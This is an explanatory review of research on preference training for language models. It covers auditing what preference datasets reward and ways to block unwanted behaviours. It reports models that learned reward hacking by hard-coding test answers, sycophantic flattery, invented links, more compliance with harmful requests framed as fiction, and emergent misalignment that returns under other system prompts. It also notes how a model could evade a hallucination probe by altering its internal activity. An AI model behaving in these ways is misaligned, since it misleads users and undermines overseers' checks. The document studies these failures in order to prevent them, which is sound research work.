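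Their percentages also depend on when they stopped direct training, which they did by hand once the model's answers had become too alike (mode collapse). If they had allowed more repetition and the maximum gain had been 45 points instead of 39, the lighter versions would have achieved 69 per cent of it instead of 80 per cent. Scoring stories one at a time can easily miss repetition. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94 per cent of the stories from the highest-rated point in training opened with the same line.

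Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds. This is enough to show that fine-tuning beat rubrics by a wide margin, but not to rank methods that differ by only a few percentage points.

Critiques from people may also be harder to learn from. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 wrote long, systematic critiques following a fixed procedure, which another language model can probably imitate more easily than human experts' varied comments. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 12,000 human critiques and measured how accurately they then chose between answers. Average accuracy fell from 62.9 to 61.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and rose from 63.1 to 65.2 per cent for Gemma3-12B. Training on people's choices alone gave about 66 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 67 per cent for Gemma3-12B, although it could also use 48,000 pairs without critiques.

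Their own method turned the human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover, trained a model to write such lists for new pairs, and rewarded the grader for covering the points as well as for choosing correctly. The grader's accuracy reached 69.2 per cent with Qwen3-4B and 70.3 per cent with Gemma3-12B, and rose further with more human critiques. A model trained against this grader scored 87.1 per cent on an instruction-following test, compared with 83.7 per cent for a model trained against a grader that had learned from choices alone. Human critiques can therefore improve a grader, but imitating them may not be enough. Some of the gain may have come from Qwen3.7-Max, the much stronger model that wrote the initial lists.

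### Saving expert labels without critiques

Written feedback isn't the only way to reduce the number of labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using only choices between pairs of answers. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback, simulated the people making the choices. The researchers compared four ways of collecting them:

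- Offline: collect every choice on the original model's answers, then train the reward model and the language model.
- Periodic: retrain both after every 25,600 choices, using the latest model's answers to collect the next batch.
- Online: update both after every 64 choices.
- Online with exploration: also select the pairs of answers from which the reward model should learn most.

To select those pairs, they attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values. The language model wrote 16 answers to a prompt, and the method chose the two for which the networks' predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it chose "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". A person's choice between the last two would reveal almost nothing about which answer is right.

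Online training is prone to collapse after a while. The researchers prevented this with a small change to the training signal for each answer:

signal = predicted probability that the answer wins − 1/2 + ε

If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of beating its rival, its signal without ε is +0.2 and the rival's is −0.2. The small positive number ε raises both. The researchers show that this works but don't explain why. One likely reason is that lowering an answer's probability can make others more likely, including some worse than either answer in the pair.

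With exploration, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same performance as 200,000 choices offline. Asghari and colleagues measured this tenfold reduction, but their projected 1,000-fold reduction at a million choices depends on extending the offline curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as they tested. The same simulator made the choices and judged the final answers, a weakness this experiment shares with Ye and Benton's.

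It is less clear that selecting informative samples helps in general. Ye and Benton tried critiquing the stories on which the cheap grader's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced better grading prompts than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested another way of selecting pairs, for online DPO with equal labelling budgets, and concluded that random selection is hard to beat.

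Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving without critiques isn't directly comparable to Ye and Benton's savings of 3 to 20 times with them, because the baselines are different. Asghari and colleagues measured against a method that already had a reward model, while Ye and Benton measured against an expert who scored every story, so part of Ye and Benton's saving would come from using any reward model.

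Their comparison of graders with and without critiques is better evidence that written critiques help, because both graders had the same amount of data and regular updates. Their retraining test also gives evidence that fresh feedback helps. The first grader was trained only on the original model's stories and did worse than the later ones, although the later ones were also trained on more critiques. Wang and colleagues found something similar with human critiques when they trained a helper model to predict how well a grader's critique would match a human one. Without updates, the helper's accuracy gradually declined as the grader changed, but regular updates kept it high.

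Critiques may matter less when the reward model is updated often. Ye and Benton's scores-only grader failed within 200 steps, but if it followed the heavy version's schedule, it received new data only every 800 steps. Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 choices, so it had little time to become outdated. They also penalised the language model for moving too far from a running average of its recent weights, whereas Ye and Benton used no KL penalty for stories. Updating the scores-only grader every 100 steps, with the same total number of expert samples, would show how much of the critiques' advantage remains.

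## Finding out what a preference dataset will teach

Most preference datasets contain no critiques, so a developer has to work out from the answers which qualities the annotators preferred. Counting words or emojis can confirm a preference the developer already suspects, but it won't reveal one that nobody thought to look for.

One approach is to prompt a language model to compress a dataset's choices into a short list of written principles, as in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025). *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) relies more on statistics, and reports finding more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as the earlier method.

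### Features that separate paired answers

Movva and colleagues first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few items in a fixed list of features:

difference ≈ sum over features of (strength × direction of the feature)

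The list has 32 features, and a typical pair activates about four. A feature's strength is positive when the first answer has more of some property and negative when the second does.

GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer in each fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's strength in those pairs. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

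None of this uses the annotators' choices, so a developer can do it before paying for any. If both answers in every pair use emojis, or neither does, adding more annotators won't show whether people like them. What a dataset can teach therefore depends on how developers generate the answers. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, took its answers from 21 different models, and they differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the topic at all. Community Alignment gave its annotators the same instructions, but its researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ more in content.

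The last step relates each feature to the choices:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × strength + γ × difference in length)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a sum of terms. β measures how strongly a feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. Without the length term, any feature common in long answers could look preferred.

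### What common datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much some properties change an answer's chance of winning. LMArena is a public website where users compare chatbots, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data come from votes on comments.

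| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
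| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The LMArena result on refusals is a safety problem. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. Anthropic's annotators had the opposite preference. Developers often mix such datasets, so the resulting model's behaviour may depend on how many pairs come from each.

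The sustainability result probably reflects annotators rejecting irrelevant advice rather than hostility to environmentalism. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, and most of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. As with emoji, a reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

An average can also hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, annotators chose answers in bullet points far more often than answers in paragraphs, yet the researchers estimate that 18 per cent of annotators preferred paragraphs.

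On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model. That is about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a lot for four active features per pair. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), a forerunner of the method, attributed much of the signal in six datasets to 5 to 10 concepts. But the third that the features miss could include rare preferences that matter.

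A feature that predicts choices may not have caused them, but a model can learn it either way. To test whether the LMArena refusals mattered for training, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of those pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and its other scores barely changed. The method had clearly found pairs that affect safety. But swapping a pair trains the model on the opposite preference instead of only removing the original one, so the gain overstates the harm the original pairs had done. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot would have changed.

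### Reading Dolci through the model

In June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published a method that does make predictions about the trained model. They applied it to Dolci, the roughly 260,000 pairs that the research institute Ai2 used to train its open model Olmo 3. Automatic rules and AI judges selected many of Dolci's chosen answers, so what a model unintentionally learns from them may not reflect what people prefer.

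The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's separate set of example answers. They then ran every pair through this model and recorded its internal activity at one layer. A sparse autoencoder broke this activity into about 65,000 features, of which about 128 were active at each token. Because the features come from the model's own activity, they describe distinctions it can already make.

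With so many features, a single behaviour is often spread across several of them. One feature might respond to bold text in web pages and another to bold text in scientific papers. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tended to be active in the same texts, which gave them 814 concepts.

### Where a concept is favoured

A developer who cares about refusals can start from that concept and look for the parts of Dolci that reward or discourage it. To support this, Bhalla and colleagues sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. If they had also sorted by the chosen answer, pairs that favoured refusal would have ended up together, and the later comparison would only have reflected the sorting.

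Each pair then gets a score for the concept. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1 per cent of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score is the average over the concept's features, and the statistic for a group is

difference = average score inside the group − average score outside it

In this invented example, the concept is refusal and consists of four features.

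| Pair | Group | Features only in the chosen answer | Features only in the rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crime fiction | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | Crime fiction | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Other | 2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Other | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average is −0.75 for crime fiction and +0.25 for the other pairs, so the difference is −1. Training on these pairs should make the model refuse less when a request is framed as crime fiction. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because chosen answers may be longer in general, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

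To see how easily chance could produce such a difference, the researchers divide it by its standard error, which gives Welch's statistic:

*z* = difference / √(variance inside / pairs inside + variance outside / pairs outside)

Both variances in the example are 0.125, so *z* is −1/0.35, or about −2.8. A typical group in Dolci has about 400 pairs, so with the same variances, a difference of only 0.05 would give a *z* of 2.8. A large *z* can therefore come from an effect too small to matter, and Bhalla and colleagues rank their findings by the size of the difference.

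They also calculate each difference separately for the odd and even rows of the dataset, and discard it if its direction differs between the two halves. This check is lenient because pure noise would have the same direction in both halves half the time, and there are over 400,000 combinations of concept and group. They get better protection against noise by ranking by the smaller of the two differences.

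### What a kind of prompt favours

Conversely, the same data can show which concepts the chosen answers favour for a given kind of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues group the features that are active on the same prompts. For each group, they select the pairs whose prompts activate those features most strongly. They then calculate the difference between the average shift from rejected to chosen answers in these pairs and the average shift in the rest of the dataset.

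Starting the analysis from the prompts makes it possible to tell whether a dataset teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, harmless ones, or both. It also reveals lessons limited to a narrow topic, which an average over the whole dataset would hide.

### Predicted and actual changes

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They compared its answers to Dolci prompts before and after training to measure how much each concept had changed. The predicted and actual changes agreed with an R-squared of 0.9 for the view that starts from concepts and 0.58 for the view that starts from prompts. Many of the prompt groups each make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

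An R-squared of 0.9 is high, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from the dataset the model had trained on, so the result is weak evidence that the predictions would hold for other kinds of requests. The predictions and the measured outcomes also came from the same sparse autoencoder, so a prediction about a feature can count as correct even if the feature's description is wrong.

A simpler method might also have done well. Counting formatting marks in the chosen and rejected answers, for example, would presumably predict some of the change. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that its approach beats having a language model read the pairs, because that model has to guess what the trained model will learn. This claim is plausible, but the post doesn't compare the two approaches, and Goodfire is building its method into Silico, a product it sells.

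### Behaviours confirmed after training

GPT-5-mini wrote descriptions of the groups and concepts from samples of their contents, and the researchers checked the descriptions by reading examples. The statistics don't use these descriptions, but they influence which findings a developer will investigate. Bhalla and colleagues followed up five suspicious patterns by testing Llama-3.1-8B before and after DPO. The last four tests in the table used 100 prompts each.

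| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Average rate of harmful responses | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | Number of links that don't work | 37 | 412 |
| Flattery on physics questions | Praise for the user, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Recognising benchmarks | Benchmarks correctly named | 8% | 25% |
| An odd genre of fan fiction | Average strength of seven typical elements | 3.26 | 3.87 |

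The increase in harmful responses has the broadest support. It also appeared in Olmo models with 7 billion parameters (from 12.0 to 13.2 per cent) and 32 billion (from 9.0 to 14.3 per cent). The rate rose from 7.4 to 19.7 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different dataset, Tulu 3, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci. Many of the pairs responsible for the increase present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the user describes a world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected answer refuses.

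The largest change was in invented links. After training, the model gave far more links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, and manual inspection showed that almost all of them were made up. An automatic check found an elevenfold increase in links that failed to load. A few of these may have been real pages that were down or blocked the request, but they could hardly explain an increase that large. Links make an answer look well researched, and a judge who doesn't click on them has no reason to mark the answer down.

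The change in flattery on physics questions is small on a seven-point scale, and another model, GPT-5.5, did the scoring. Still, it shows what a general test can miss, because DPO changed the model's overall score on a set of 15 sycophancy tests only slightly. The preference pairs show how the model learned to flatter. In one, a user complains that nobody will explain what a photon is. The chosen answer calls this concern "profoundly valid" and then sets out to give a physical explanation. The rejected answer gives a vague definition and then praises its own accuracy. Almost anyone would choose the first answer, but that choice also trains the model to flatter.

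The rise in benchmark recognition is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its meaning is less clear. According to the paper's appendix, the model had to identify benchmarks from descriptions with the names removed. The main text instead describes questions built around individual test items. A model that can identify a benchmark from its description has not necessarily seen the answers, and may not notice when someone is testing it.

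In the fan fiction, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers describe the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. Nobody would have written a test for this, which is the best argument for searching a dataset without deciding in advance what to look for. However, the model already scored 3.26 before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues later found a much larger cluster of these stories in the fine-tuning data, so preference training strengthened a tendency the model already had.

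These results show that the method can find real problems. We can't tell from them how often it raises false alarms, because the researchers selected the most striking patterns and don't report how many other high-ranking predictions failed. A confirmed prediction also doesn't prove that the flagged pairs caused the change, and removing those pairs didn't always reduce the behaviour.

Planting a known fault avoids some of these problems. Bhalla and colleagues altered about 5 per cent of the training data so that the favoured answers mentioned goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers on a set of standard tests. Goodfire reports that the pipeline identified the fault. But a fault in 5 per cent of the pairs is easy to find, since it is about 50 times as common as many of the prompt groups in Dolci.

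### Why the data and checkpoints had to be open

Most companies release a finished model at best, which isn't enough for this kind of work. Goodfire needed the individual pairs, saved copies of the model from before preference training, the training recipe, and a standard set of tests, according to a September article by Ai2 (2026). From the finished model alone, researchers could have measured how often it complied with harmful requests, but not whether preference training had made it comply more often. Having the pairs as well let them trace part of the increase to particular examples.

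Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, told Ai2 that the team could change one part of the process and measure the effect instead of having to guess which part was responsible. For example, without access to the earlier fine-tuning data, the researchers might have blamed the fan fiction habit entirely on the preference pairs.

Ai2 has an interest in promoting openness, and its article is imprecise about which model was tested. It says preference training made Olmo more willing to write the fish stories, but the published before-and-after test used Llama-3.1-8B. Its broader argument is still sound. A company can inspect its own data in private, but outsiders can check the results only if the company publishes the preference pairs and the checkpoints. Movva and colleagues' method needs only the pairs.

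### Which features training changes

One can also look for the lessons after training, by examining what changed inside the model. Ordinary training makes this difficult because it adjusts billions of numbers at once. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, got around the problem by freezing the model and training only a small add-on, or adapter, that strengthens or weakens sparse autoencoder features at one layer:

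new activity = original activity + sum over features of (adjustment × direction of the feature)

The adapter can act only through these features, so researchers can see from them what it has learned. Ferrao and colleagues trained it with SimPO, a method similar to DPO, on UltraFeedback, another widely used preference dataset. They used two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

An automatic classifier then used the features' written descriptions to pick out two kinds. "Alignment" features concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concern formatting and punctuation. The classifier's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to good. The table shows each kind's share of the active features before training and the relative change in that share caused by the adapter. The last column gives the training loss with the adapter's adjustments to those features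 switched off.

| Model | Kind of feature | Share before | Relative change | Loss when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Alignment | 22.8% | −44% | 2.63 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Style | 19.4% | +155% | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Alignment | 19.2% | −54% | 2.67 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Style | 11.7% | +256% | 3.21 |

For the smaller model, the adapter had reduced the loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Switching off the style adjustments undid 58 per cent of that improvement, while switching off the alignment adjustments undid 1 per cent. For the larger model, the adapter had reduced the loss from 6.09 to 2.46, and the same two changes undid 21 and 6 per cent of the improvement. Formatting therefore did much more than ethics or honesty to help the models tell chosen answers from rejected ones, which fits the strong preference for headings and lists on LMArena.

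The fall in alignment features is less alarming than it looks, because they are measured as a share of all features, and that share shrinks when style's share grows. In the smaller model, the growth in style alone would have cut the share of all other features by 37 per cent, which accounts for most of the 44 per cent fall in alignment features. In the larger model, the share of alignment features fell by clearly more than this effect explains, but the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose slightly, from 61.0 to 62.1.

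An adapter may also learn something different from what ordinary training would teach. With the adapter, the larger model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.7 per cent to zero, whereas ordinary training on the same kind of data gave a score of 77.8 per cent. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features the adapter used for formatting and other preferences were entangled with those needed for mathematics. Their method is therefore more useful for finding out what UltraFeedback rewards than for predicting how a normally trained model will behave.

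## Ways to block or strengthen a behaviour during preference training

If a dataset rewards bold text as well as accuracy, discarding every pair in which the chosen answer has more bold text would also discard much of what the pairs teach about accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues compare four more selective methods: changing the reward, asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, steering the model's internal activity, and filtering out particular examples or words. They argue that all four rest on the idea that training need not make the model use more bold text if something else already accounts for the bold text in the chosen answers.

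### Treating the reward as a sum of concept scores

The argument starts from the best solution under a KL penalty, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β). Bhalla and colleagues assume that the reward combines separate concepts, such as accuracy, politeness and formatting. A classifier for each concept gives every answer a score *c*, which is higher the more clearly the answer shows the concept. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores:

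reward = log *c*₁ + log *c*₂ + log *c*₃ + …

Putting this into the solution turns the sum into a product:

new probability ∝ starting probability × (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × …)^(1/β)

Each concept therefore multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor. Dividing the probability by one of these factors removes that concept's influence and leaves the others unchanged. This is the same as subtracting the factor's logarithm from the reward.

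The derivation assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. Bold text and tables often appear together, so a classifier for bold text will partly detect tables, and removing its score will discourage both. If clear explanations also tend to use bold text, the model loses some of its reward for clarity. Most of the failures that Bhalla and colleagues later saw on real data came from concepts correlated in this way.

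### Subtracting a concept from the reward

The most direct use of this result is reward shaping, which subtracts the concept's score during training:

new reward = reward − λ × concept score

Suppose a correct answer in plain text has a reward of 1.0, and a wrong answer in bold has a reward of 1.2, of which 0.6 is for the formatting. If the two are equally likely before training and β is 0.5, training makes the wrong answer about 1.5 times as likely as the correct one, because exp(0.2/0.5) is about 1.5. Setting λ to 1 removes the formatting reward, so the wrong answer's reward falls to 0.6 and the correct answer becomes about 2.2 times as likely as the wrong one.

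A developer has to choose λ carefully. In the same example, a correct answer in bold would have a reward of 1.6. At λ = 1 this falls to 1.0, the same as the plain version, so the formatting no longer affects the reward. At λ = 2 it falls to 0.4, and the model learns to prefer plain text by 3.3 to 1. A negative λ strengthens a behaviour, even one with only a weak reward in the data.

The concept score can come from a sparse autoencoder feature or from a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a concept from the model's internal activity. DPO has no separate reward to subtract the score from, so the correction goes into the loss for each pair:

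loss = −log σ(β × *D* + λ × *C*)

The function σ(*z*) is 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. *D* is how much training has raised the log probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and *C* is the chosen answer's concept score minus the rejected answer's. Ordinary DPO has only the first term.

The strength of the push from each pair is proportional to 1 − σ. At the start of training *D* is zero, so the strength is 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer has the bold text and λ × *C* is 2, the strength falls to 0.12. If the rejected answer has it and λ × *C* is −2, the strength rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the annotator chose the answer without bold text. Ryan Park and colleagues used a similar correction in 2024 to stop DPO from making answers longer.

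### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, trains as usual, and removes the request afterwards. This needs no access to the model's internals. Two teams developed the method at the same time.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. Blocking Spanish also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less, though this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

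In terms of the reward formula, the instruction supplies a concept score:

concept score = log (probability of the answer with the request / probability without it)

The self-distillation method SDPO makes tokens more likely when they score high on a similar ratio. In inoculation prompting, a high score instead means that the request already explains the answer, so the model has less to learn from it.

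Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers in Spanish 10 per cent of the time on its own and 60 per cent of the time when asked to, and that 80 per cent of the training answers are in Spanish. If the training prompts don't ask for Spanish, training has to raise the odds of Spanish from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 1, a factor of 36. If they do ask for it, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and only have to rise by a factor of 2.7. If the same 2.7-fold increase applies when the request is removed after training, the model will answer in Spanish about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it had been trained without the request.

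Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on more harmful habits. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2-7B on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than before training, even though every training example cheated. It presumably also learned correct syntax and instruction-following from these examples.

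In another experiment, on flattery, Gemma 2B learned from conversations in which users proposed correct solutions to arithmetic problems and the model praised the users and confirmed their solutions. Because these users were never wrong, ordinary training also taught the model to confirm wrong solutions. Telling the model in each training prompt that the user's solution was correct reduced this problem. Telling it to praise the user reduced the amount of praise, but mostly didn't stop it from confirming wrong solutions. The instruction therefore has to describe the exact behaviour the developer wants to block.

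Small differences in wording can matter too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest testing candidate instructions on the model before training and using the one that brings out the unwanted behaviour most strongly. This fits the formula, since that instruction gives the highest concept score. In four tests, the correlation between an instruction's initial effect and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The approach failed in a fifth test, where the untrained model ignored the instructions.

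The method may also stop a narrow fault in the training data from causing much broader misbehaviour. Models trained on such a fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to express hostile or harmful views in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the broad misalignment almost disappeared. The models still wrote insecure code, which the instruction had not mentioned.

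However, a behaviour that disappears under ordinary prompts may return under others. Tan and colleagues brought the misalignment back fairly easily by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with the same evil-assistant instruction and found misaligned answers under several system prompts, including harmless ones. A developer who tested the model only with its default prompt could easily miss the problem. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

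Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, so neither tested the method on preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues adapted it to DPO by adding the request only when the model processed the chosen answer.

### Steering the model while it trains

A steering vector makes a concept more likely when added to a model's internal activity. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer can extract one automatically from a description of the trait. The vector is the model's average activity on answers that show the trait minus its average activity on answers that don't.

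Adding the flattery vector during training and removing it afterwards blocks the model from learning flattery. The vector already makes flattering answers likely, so the model can fit the data without changing its weights towards flattery. Inoculation prompting works for the same reason. Steering against a trait during training strengthens it, because the weights have to change more to compensate.

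Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed the same year, removes the concept from the model's activity during training instead of adding more of it. If the activity has a strength of 2 along the flattery direction, steering by 3 raises it to 5, while ablation reduces it to 0. The model then can't use that direction to fit the training data, although it may learn the same behaviour another way. Bhalla and colleagues note that researchers first tested these and similar methods mainly on small datasets designed to teach a model an unwanted habit.

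Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a related approach that fails. Training a model on mathematics solutions written in the voice of a pirate teaches it both mathematics and pirate speech. If the pirate directions are removed from each weight update, the model learns to produce pirate speech another way, because the data still reward it. Goodfire concludes that a method should change what the model needs to learn, since blocking one way of learning it won't last. The essay gives no measurements for this example, but the explanation fits how steering and inoculation prompting work.

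### Filtering examples or words

Filtering removes the data that teaches an unwanted behaviour. The simplest version drops whole examples, even if only a few words in a long answer are objectionable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens during pretraining. They tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology.

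To label the tokens, the researchers used about 600 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 that concerned medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would be labelled as a whole. Running this procedure on all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

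They then tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. Loss masking leaves a medical token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. With removal, their largest, 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the figure was only about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse on science outside biology and medicine.

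The removal was also hard to undo. Further training on medical text eventually restored the lost ability, but this took 13 times as many tokens as it did after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model.

These results don't transfer directly to preference training. A model that never reads about medicine can't know much about it, but a model already knows how to flatter before preference training starts, so filtering preference data can only stop training from making flattery more common. Filtering also can't strengthen a behaviour beyond what the remaining data teach, while reward shaping and steering can.

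### Giving the reason for a preference

All these methods require the developer to identify what the model should not learn. An annotator could instead explain what it should learn, an approach Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried with simulated robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They called their method ReCouPLe.

In their example, an annotator wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward for redness fits the choices as well as a reward for size. The annotator therefore adds a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits the reward for each movement of the robot into two parts:

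reward = part along the reason + remaining part

Training makes the first part predict the annotator's choices. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remaining parts of the two movements towards equality, so that they can't influence the choice. Another term keeps the first part from accounting for the whole reward.

Suppose ordinary training gives a box 2 points for being large or 1 for being small, plus 3 if it is red. A large red box correctly beats a small blue one by 5 points to 1. But if the colours are swapped, the small red box beats the large blue one by 4 to 2. Once the parts of the score other than size are equal, colour contributes nothing and the large box wins in both cases.

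In simulations with swapped colours, Hwang and colleagues report that their method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the methods they compared it with. On new tasks, robots trained with the resulting rewards performed up to twice as well. Both results used synthetic preferences.

The reason probably wouldn't have been enough in a single task. The robot's reward model hadn't already learned what "large" looks like, so it could have associated the word with red. The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, while the reason stayed the same, which would have made that mistake less likely. A language model can already distinguish accuracy from flattery, so a written reason might help it more, but ReCouPLe's experiments covered only robot movements.

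### Using internal features as the reward

Reward shaping adjusts an existing reward with a score computed from the model's internal activity. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses such scores as the reward itself, for behaviour that takes a lot of work to check in other ways. Its main example is hallucination, where a model states invented facts. A probe estimates from the internal activity whether a claim is likely to be false, and reinforcement learning favours answers that the probe scores as reliable.

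If the probe read the activity of the model being trained, the model could learn to evade it by changing that activity until the probe stopped detecting false claims, while still making the same claims. Goodfire therefore runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the trained model's answers. Changes in the trained model's activity then affect the reward only if they change the words of its answers. Goodfire says that this method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations when applied to the trained model.

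Goodfire's *Train language models with the precision of writing software* reports that the method reduced hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B by 58 per cent, with no loss on benchmarks. The probe cost about 90 times less than using a language model as a judge. This is a large improvement in honesty if it holds up, but the result comes from a page that advertises the company's product. The probe is a proxy reward and depends on what the original model represents as true. It should work best when the model is uncertain, and may miss false claims in which the model has high confidence.

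### Testing the methods on planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues compared the four main methods on five traits, including the goblin habit they planted in Dolci. For each trait, they altered about 5 per cent of both the example answers and the preference pairs, then tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new pairs, each with a chosen answer that showed the trait and a neutral rejected answer. They had to alter the example answers too, because preference training can't easily strengthen a behaviour the model almost never shows.

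The researchers also extracted a steering vector for each trait and tested how well it detected the trait in existing answers and how strongly it produced the trait in new ones. In the table, a detection score of 1 is perfect, and a judge rated the trait in steered answers from 0 to 2.

| Trait | What the altered answers do | Detection | Trait in steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Work the word "goblin" into explanations | 1.00 | 0.90 |
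| Cheerfulness | Use an upbeat tone and exclamation marks | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Conflict avoidance | Take no position on disputed questions | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Formality | Use bureaucratic wording | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Overconfidence | Make sweeping claims without any doubt | 0.97 | 1.60 |

A vector that detects a trait well doesn't always produce it. The conflict-avoidance vector hardly changed the model's answers, perhaps because few of the test prompts involved a disputed question.

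Preference training on the altered data taught the model all five traits. About half of its answers included goblins, ten times their share of the training data, probably because the altered pairs all favoured goblins and almost nothing in the rest of the dataset discouraged them.

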